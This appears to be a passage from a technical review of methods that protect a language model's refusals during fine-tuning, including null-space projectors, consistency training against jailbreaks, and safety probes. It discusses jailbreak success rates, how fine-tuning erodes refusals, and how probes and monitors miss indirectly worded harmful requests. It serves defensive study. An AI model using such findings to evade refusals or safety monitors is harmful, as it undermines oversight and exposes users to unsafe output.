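The projector therefore holds the unsafe answer fixed even though the developer never recorded it. In this small example it also leaves no direction free for learning. A real layer has many more directions, but the same thing can happen wherever the states of answered requests are combinations of recorded states.

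The filter may also leave very few prompts. At 10.4%, the highest average refusal rate that Chowdhury and colleagues report, applying a wrapper to 520 requests would yield about 54 refusals. Recording all 520 would include about 466 prompts that the model did not refuse.

Wrapped prompts also contain more tokens. Shared text before the request adds its directions only once, but text after the request has different states in each prompt. If 60 tokens follow the request, they produce 3,240 vectors across 54 prompts, in a layer that may have only 4,096 input coordinates. Leaving these tokens out would use fewer dimensions but break the exact guarantee, because the template tokens attend to them.

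**Plain states as targets.** Let x_p be the state of a plain request and x_w that of its wrapped version. Preserving the layer's response to the wrapped request requires ΔWx_w = 0. Making the layer treat it like the plain one requires

(W + ΔW)x_w = Wx_p, so ΔWx_w = W(x_p − x_w)

Both conditions can hold only if W(x_p − x_w) = 0, meaning the layer already gives the two versions the same output. Otherwise, the developer has to change the model. Using plain states as targets is therefore a form of safety training rather than a preservation constraint.

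The two can still work together. If P is the exact projector built from plain requests and d = x_w − x_p, then Pd = Px_w because Px_p = 0. Provided that Pd is not zero, the update

ΔW = −Wd(Pd)ᵀ / ‖Pd‖²

gives the wrapped request the plain one's output and leaves the layer's output on every recorded plain state unchanged. In the example, this is the row (0, 0, 1). The leakage that exposes a wrapped request to damage is thus also what makes the repair possible. If the leakage is zero, no update that passes through P can improve the response.

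The developer would record the model's states on jailbreak-wrapped requests only after the repair, as with languages in which the model seldom refuses. The developer would then build a second projector for the customer's fine-tuning.

### Training wrapped requests to match plain ones

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this kind of training on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In activation consistency training (ACT), they penalise the difference

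‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(plain)‖²

averaged over all layers and the tokens that end both prompts. Here θ₀ stands for the weights before training and θ for the current ones. A preservation penalty would instead compare h_θ(wrapped) with h_θ₀(wrapped), so it would be zero at the start. The ACT penalty starts above zero whenever the wrapper has changed the states, and training reduces it by changing the model.

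Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The filter on the plain request is essential because consistency training can otherwise teach the model to answer harmful requests whether or not they are wrapped.

They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the answer it gave to the plain one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate on two sets of jailbreaks was 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. BCT also made the model more cautious. After BCT, the model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

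Matching hidden states was therefore the weaker defence, at least in this form. One reason may be that ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which can be very few if the jailbreak adds text after the request. A model can also behave consistently without matching states. In a related experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken view), BCT made Gemma 3 4B more consistent even though the states for the two prompts moved further apart.

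The choice of target also matters. Irpan and colleagues take the plain request's states from the original model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version that recomputes them at each step, apparently from the model in training, so the target can change. Neither version directly keeps the plain request's states from changing, which a projector built from plain requests could do during the repair.

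Suitable pairs are hard to collect because each needs a jailbreak that works on the target model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses 100 pairs per model for this reason. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also uses 100, drawn from HarmBench, and tests on 100 different requests in the same format. Both use fewer harmful requests than the 220 at which GuardSpace's protection levelled off, although the two kinds of method may need different amounts of data.

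### Testing plain and wrapped requests separately

These consistency methods train on jailbreaks but do not build a safety subspace. AlphaSteer comes closer because it uses a null space and Sheng and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks. However, it preserves the hidden states of harmless prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The evidence for projectors that protect refusals during fine-tuning comes from plain requests. Zhang and colleagues expect GuardSpace to work on unseen harmful prompts if the estimation set covers enough "patterns of malicious purposes", but their main experiments do not report a separate score for requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested CWAC on explicit harmful prompts, and they leave more advanced jailbreaks to future work. Their prompt pool includes JailbreakBench, but the harmful entries in that dataset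 are plain requests that researchers are meant to turn into jailbreaks.

An overall refusal rate for wrapped requests would not be enough to judge a projector. If the rate falls from 5% before fine-tuning to 3% afterwards, the drop looks small, but the model could have lost two-fifths of its refusals. Researchers would need to identify the wrapped requests that the original model refused, then report how many the fine-tuned model still refuses when the estimation set includes wrapped prompts and when it doesn't. Some of the test wrappers should be absent from both estimation sets, since an attacker can write new ones. Milder framings would be the most useful, because the original model still refuses enough of those requests to measure a difference between the projectors.

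## Whether protection reaches harms that were never sampled

No estimation set can include every harmful request a model will receive, so a projector is useful only if its protection extends to requests the developer never sampled. The exact guarantee does not cover such requests. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who left one kind of hateful text out of the estimation set and found no loss of safety on it. This is encouraging, but the omitted kind was very similar to the kinds they sampled.

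### The condition for transfer

As before, the projected update changes a layer's output on an unsampled state x by ΔWPx. The size of this change has a limit:

‖ΔWPx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖Px‖ = ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖ · √leakage(x)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the greatest length that ΔW can give a unit vector. The bound grows with the square root of the leakage, so even a small leakage can matter. A leakage of 1% allows up to a tenth of the change that 100% would allow, and 9% allows up to three-tenths.

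The limit applies to the size of the change, not its direction. In the three-dimensional example, the unsampled states (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1) both have a leakage of 1/11. The projected update (0, 0, 2) raises the layer's output by 2 on the first state and lowers it by 2 on the second. If a higher output leads to refusal, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to refuse the first request and less likely to refuse the second.

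Changes in early layers also alter the inputs of later ones, as they do when a changed weight lacks a projector. Once an unsampled prompt reaches a layer where it has some leakage, the layers above can drift even if their own leakage is zero. Suppose that each layer adds a change of at most b and multiplies the change it receives by at most a. After L layers, the total is at most

b(1 + a + a² + … + aᴸ⁻¹)

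With 32 layers, this limit is 32b if a is 1 and about 201b if a is 1.1. Real changes partly cancel, so a model probably stays far below it. Still, low leakage in the last few layers is not enough to show that a prompt is safe.

Some leakage is almost unavoidable in Llama 2's first attention layer, where every occurrence of a token has the same vector. Suppose an estimation set uses 1,500 different tokens, which span at most 1,500 of the 4,096 dimensions. If a new word's vector pointed in a random direction, its expected leakage would be at least 1 − 1,500/4,096, or 63%. The real figure is probably lower because related words have similar vectors. But a new kind of harm usually involves new words, so transfer will nearly always be approximate.

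If the model scores "I cannot" far above "Sure", fine-tuning has to shift the scores a lot to change the answer. When the model only just refuses a request, leakage must be much lower to preserve the refusal, and an average over many prompts can hide such requests.

### The held-out test on ToxiGen

Zhang and colleagues built a projector from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and tested it on 340 ToxiGen prompts about disability. The counts of unsafe answers in the table were calculated from the reported percentages.

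| Model | Unsafe answers | HS (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 0.59 | 13.8 |
| LoRA | 117 | 34.41 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 13 | 3.82 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 2 | 0.59 | 28.0 |

GuardSpace prevented the whole increase in unsafe answers seen with LoRA. It also did better than AsFT, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally safe. It is less certain that GuardSpace lost no safety at all, because 2 of its 340 answers were unsafe, a rate with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.1%.

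The accuracy figures make it unclear which GuardSpace model was tested. All three fine-tuned models have the same accuracy here as in the main GSM8K experiment. This is expected for LoRA and AsFT, which don't use the projector, so the same models could have been used in both experiments. GuardSpace had a new projector and therefore needed a new training run. Its accuracy may have been 28.0% again by coincidence, since it ranged only from 26.8% to 28.2% in the experiment on the number of prompts. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues may have reused the accuracy figure or the model from the main experiment.

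Even taken at face value, the result covers a new target for hateful text, disability, but not a new type of harm. All four categories contain machine-generated statements about social groups from the same dataset, so the disability prompts probably share much of their format, tone and vocabulary with the rest. A projector that protected only these shared features could pass the test without protecting refusals of requests about explosives or fraud. Using one dataset probably also made the test easier, since Joad and colleagues found a smaller angle between two kinds of harm from one dataset than between general safety prompts from two datasets.

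Zhang and colleagues conclude that the projector captures a "transferable harmfulness subspace". Their test can't establish this because it had no harmless-prompt control, so the protection could come from features that all text shares. They also claim robustness to unseen "attack families", but the experiment changed the group the text was about, not the method of attack.

### What an embedding similarity of 0.2635 can show

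Zhang and colleagues checked how far the estimation prompts were from prompts about disability using a text-embedding model, which converts a text into a vector meant to reflect its meaning. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.2635. They take this low value as confirmation that the sets are "semantically disjoint".

A low average can also arise when both sets cover the same subject. Let each embedding have length one, and let ā and b̄ be the average embeddings of the two sets. The average similarity over all pairs is then

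āᵀb̄

If the sets had the same average embedding, this would equal the squared length of that embedding. A length of 0.513 would give 0.2635, so two random samples from a single category could produce the reported value if the prompts in that category varied enough.

The similarity within each set would provide a baseline. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 18 prompt datasets, the average similarity was 0.635 for texts from the same dataset and 0.545 for texts from different ones. These values can't be compared directly with 0.2635, because similarities depend on the embedding model. But the gap of 0.09 shows that a cross-set average means little without the within-set average. If the ToxiGen categories had a within-set similarity of 0.30, the disability prompts would be only slightly unusual, whereas at 0.70 they would be very different.

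Even with a baseline, similarity would be a poor substitute for leakage. In the three-dimensional example, the sampled states are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). The state (0, 1, 0) has cosines of only 0.32 and 0.55 with them, but it lies in their span, so its leakage is zero. The state (3, 1, 1) has cosines of 0.95 and 0.92 but a leakage of 9%. Zhang and colleagues had already computed P for every layer, so they could have run the disability prompts through the original model once and measured their leakage.

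### Three other benchmarks

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on GSM8K on three other sets of harmful prompts. They don't say which projector they used, but it was presumably the default, built from prompts in either RealToxicityPrompts or SORRY-Bench. The last column below gives the share of LoRA's increase that GuardSpace prevented. The other figures are percentages of test prompts.

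| Test set and measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, HS | 5.04 | 77.10 | 23.66 | 4.12 | 101% |
| OR-Bench, ASR | 0.61 | 85.80 | 24.43 | 0.61 | 100% |
| HEx-PHI, HS | 15.15 | 59.09 | 12.73 | 18.79 | 92% |
| HEx-PHI, ASR | 1.52 | 73.33 | 13.64 | 3.33 | 97% |
| ToxiGen, HS | 0.66 | 34.77 | 7.95 | 2.32 | 95% |
| ToxiGen, ASR | 7.95 | 77.81 | 30.00 | 12.91 | 93% |

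Protection was complete on OR-Bench and slightly less complete on the other two sets. The clearest loss was on ToxiGen, where, judging by the percentages, the original model answered 24 of 302 prompts and the GuardSpace model answered 39. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The other increases over the original model were smaller relative to their sampling error.

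On HEx-PHI, GuardSpace has a higher HS than AsFT (62 answers flagged as unsafe, compared with 42) but a much lower ASR (11 successful attacks, compared with 45). The two measures also differ for the original model. The classifier flagged 50 of its 330 answers as unsafe, but only 5 counted as successful attacks, so at least 45 flagged answers were not successful attacks. The classifier may flag an answer because of the subject of the request, even when the model declines it.

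The ASR therefore seems the better measure of lost refusals on HEx-PHI. Judged by HS alone, the model would appear safer after fine-tuning with AsFT than before, even though successful attacks rose ninefold.

On ToxiGen, the ASR is higher than the HS. The LoRA model had 235 successful attacks, but the classifier flagged only 105 answers as unsafe, so at least 130 of the successes were not flagged. This is plausible because ToxiGen consists of statements, and a model can comment on a hateful statement without refusing or endorsing it. The 15 additional successes against GuardSpace therefore may not all have produced harmful answers, and the number of unsafe answers rose by only 5.

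GuardSpace's HS was 0.59% on the ToxiGen disability prompts, with a projector built from other ToxiGen categories, and 2.32% on the other ToxiGen test, with what was presumably the default projector. Sampling from the same dataset might have helped, but the disability prompts were probably easier, because AsFT, which has no projector, also had a lower HS on them (3.82% against 7.95%). That could explain most of the difference for GuardSpace.

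### Whether the test prompts were really unseen

A transfer test needs separate prompts for estimating the projector, for any harmful examples in the training data, and for measuring safety. GuardSpace's main experiment used a different dataset for each. The default projector came from the disputed collection, the harmful training examples from a corpus released with a paper on removing knowledge from models, and the test prompts from BeaverTails. HS fell from 52.0% to 3.6% when Zhang and colleagues added the projector, which is therefore evidence of transfer to a new dataset.

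They also varied the share of harmful training examples. As that share rose from zero to 20%, LoRA's HS rose from 8.8% to 60.0%, while GuardSpace's went from 2.8% to 2.4% and never exceeded 3.6%. GuardSpace's result suggests that fine-tuning could not easily remove refusals through the exposed part of the BeaverTails states, because otherwise more harmful examples should have produced more unsafe answers.

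However, a new dataset may not contain new kinds of harm. If the projector's prompts came from SORRY-Bench, they covered many topics, probably including most of those in BeaverTails, and the experiment would mainly show that protection extends to new wording. If the prompts were sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the result would be much stronger evidence that protection extends to new kinds of harm.

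The separation is much less clear for CWAC because Peng and colleagues don't identify the prompts used to estimate the projector or describe a split between estimation and test data. They also describe the harmful prompts in the penalty on feature changes as held out, but their training algorithm draws those prompts from ℋ, the same set that defines the projector.

The runs with poisoned training data may also have left no prompts for testing. When half of the training data is harmful, the default 5,000 examples would need to include 2,500 harmful ones, but the appendix lists only 2,460 prompts in the whole pool. Peng and colleagues may have used smaller training sets or additional data, but they don't say so.

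In the ablation on Llama-2-7B, projection alone lowered the average HS from 50.15% to 14.49%. Suppose that a fraction f of the test prompts had been in the estimation set, that the model refused all of those after fine-tuning, and that the projector had no effect on the rest. The HS would then be (1 − f) × 50.15%, which equals 14.49% when f is 0.71. An overlap of 71% could therefore explain the whole improvement without any transfer.

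That is an extreme case. CWAC projects only one matrix per layer and doesn't fully protect even the sampled prompts. In the poisoned runs on SST-2, CWAC's HS rose from 10.5% when 5% of the examples were harmful to 30.8% when 50% were. If every changed matrix had been projected exactly, sampled prompts could not have contributed to this rise. With CWAC's partial projection they could have, so we can't tell from the rise whether the test prompts were new.

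### Probes that fail on new datasets

Research on probes gives a reason to doubt that protection transfers easily to harms that were never sampled. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether a prompt is harmful. Probes are often nearly perfect on prompts from the datasets used to train them but much less accurate on prompts from other datasets.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's final-layer state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and each probe's harmful prompts came from one of two datasets. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, but they recognised only 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. Scores close to zero are worse than guessing, so the probes must have relied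 on cues that made harmful prompts look harmless. Grammar may have been one such cue, because one of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly commands.

Wang and colleagues then removed the harmful content from harmful prompts but kept their sentence structure, for instance by turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes misclassified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench versions to change their structure, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%, so the probes had learned how the requests were phrased more than whether they were harmful.

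The models themselves did not have this problem. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful.

Fomin trained probes on a wider range of data that covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary text. He held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across the four models he tested, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and found a similar drop, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best probe.

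Performance depended heavily on which dataset was missing. Fomin's probe recognised 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when it had trained on examples from neither set. Wang and colleagues reported lower rates for the same model, at 15.2% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 7.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench. The studies used different classifiers, but the comparison suggests that training on a wider variety of datasets helps.

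### What probe failures imply for a projector

A probe has to find a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas a null-space projector only has to span the harmful prompts' hidden states, whether or not harmless states lie in the same span. The two methods can therefore fail on different prompts.

Suppose a probe in the three-dimensional example classifies a state as harmful if its second coordinate exceeds 0.5. It would miss the harmful state (3, 0.2, 0), which has zero leakage under the projector built from (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). It would correctly flag the harmful state (3, 2, 3), which has a leakage of 9/22, or 41%. A probe's accuracy on a new dataset therefore can't be used as a substitute for measuring the projector's leakage on that dataset.

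The failures are more relevant to contrast methods, since a difference in means can reflect topic or phrasing instead of harm. If the harmful prompts are questions and the harmless ones are commands, protecting the resulting direction might do little to preserve refusals of harmful commands.

The main concern for null-space projectors is that hidden states depend strongly on which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from Llama's final-layer states. Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states along two main directions and found that prompts from unseen datasets formed separate clusters. This shows that a new dataset can bring its own features, which the estimation set may not cover. The plot does not demonstrate high leakage, because such a cluster could still lie inside a span with thousands of dimensions.

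Fomin also found that the directions that identify datasets overlap with those a safety probe uses. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered the probe's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. If a new dataset's distinctive directions are left unprotected, fine-tuning might therefore disturb some of the safety signal too. Fomin tested classifiers and did not fine-tune the models, so this remains untested.

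Blunt wording is another cue that both models and probes use. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that when a harmful request is worded indirectly, models are more likely to answer it and probes are more likely to miss it. An estimation set such as AdvBench, whose requests are short and blunt, may therefore give little information about indirect requests that the model only just refuses, and a small shift could remove those refusals.

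### Leaving out one kind of harm at a time

An adequate test would use several very different kinds of harm and leave out each one in turn. Researchers might choose hate speech, explosives, fraud, self-harm, malware and invasion of privacy. For each category, they would build a projector from 540 prompts, 108 from each of the other five. A reference projector would use 90 prompts from each of the six. Equal totals matter because Zhang and colleagues found that smaller estimation sets can give much weaker protection. The projectors should also use the same number of recorded tokens and leave the same number of directions free in each layer.

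The eighth projector would be the harmless-prompt control described earlier, built from 540 prompts. The rewriting method from Wang and colleagues could produce these prompts by removing the harmful content from the reference prompts while keeping their structure.

The researchers would then fine-tune the same model on the same data nine times, once with each of the eight projectors and once with none. Running each condition three times would bring the total to 27 runs. Any harmful training examples should come from a separate collection.

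The test prompts for each category should come from datasets not used in the estimation sets, and the researchers should remove near-duplicates. A second group of test prompts from the estimation datasets would help separate the effect of a new topic from that of a new dataset. With 300 prompts per group, the 95% interval around an HS of 5% extends about 2.5 points either way. Some requests should use indirect wording, provided the original model still refuses them.

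Before fine-tuning, the researchers should measure leakage at each layer for the test prompts and for the tokens that open the reply. Afterwards, they should report HS, ASR and how many of its original refusals the model lost. Reporting leakage beside HS would help explain the result for each left-out category.

| Leakage | HS after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The sampled harms already cover this one |
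| High | Low | This training run did not use the exposed directions to weaken refusals |
| High | High | The category probably needs prompts of its own |
| Low | High | Small changes added up across layers, or the model only just refused these requests to begin with |

The second row would not guarantee safety with other training data, because a different customer's examples could use the exposed directions. Repeating the test with a second fine-tuning task would give some idea of how much this matters.

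The researchers should also report each category separately. If five categories had an HS of 3% and the sixth had 45%, the average would be 10%, which is better than many defences achieve in the published comparisons.
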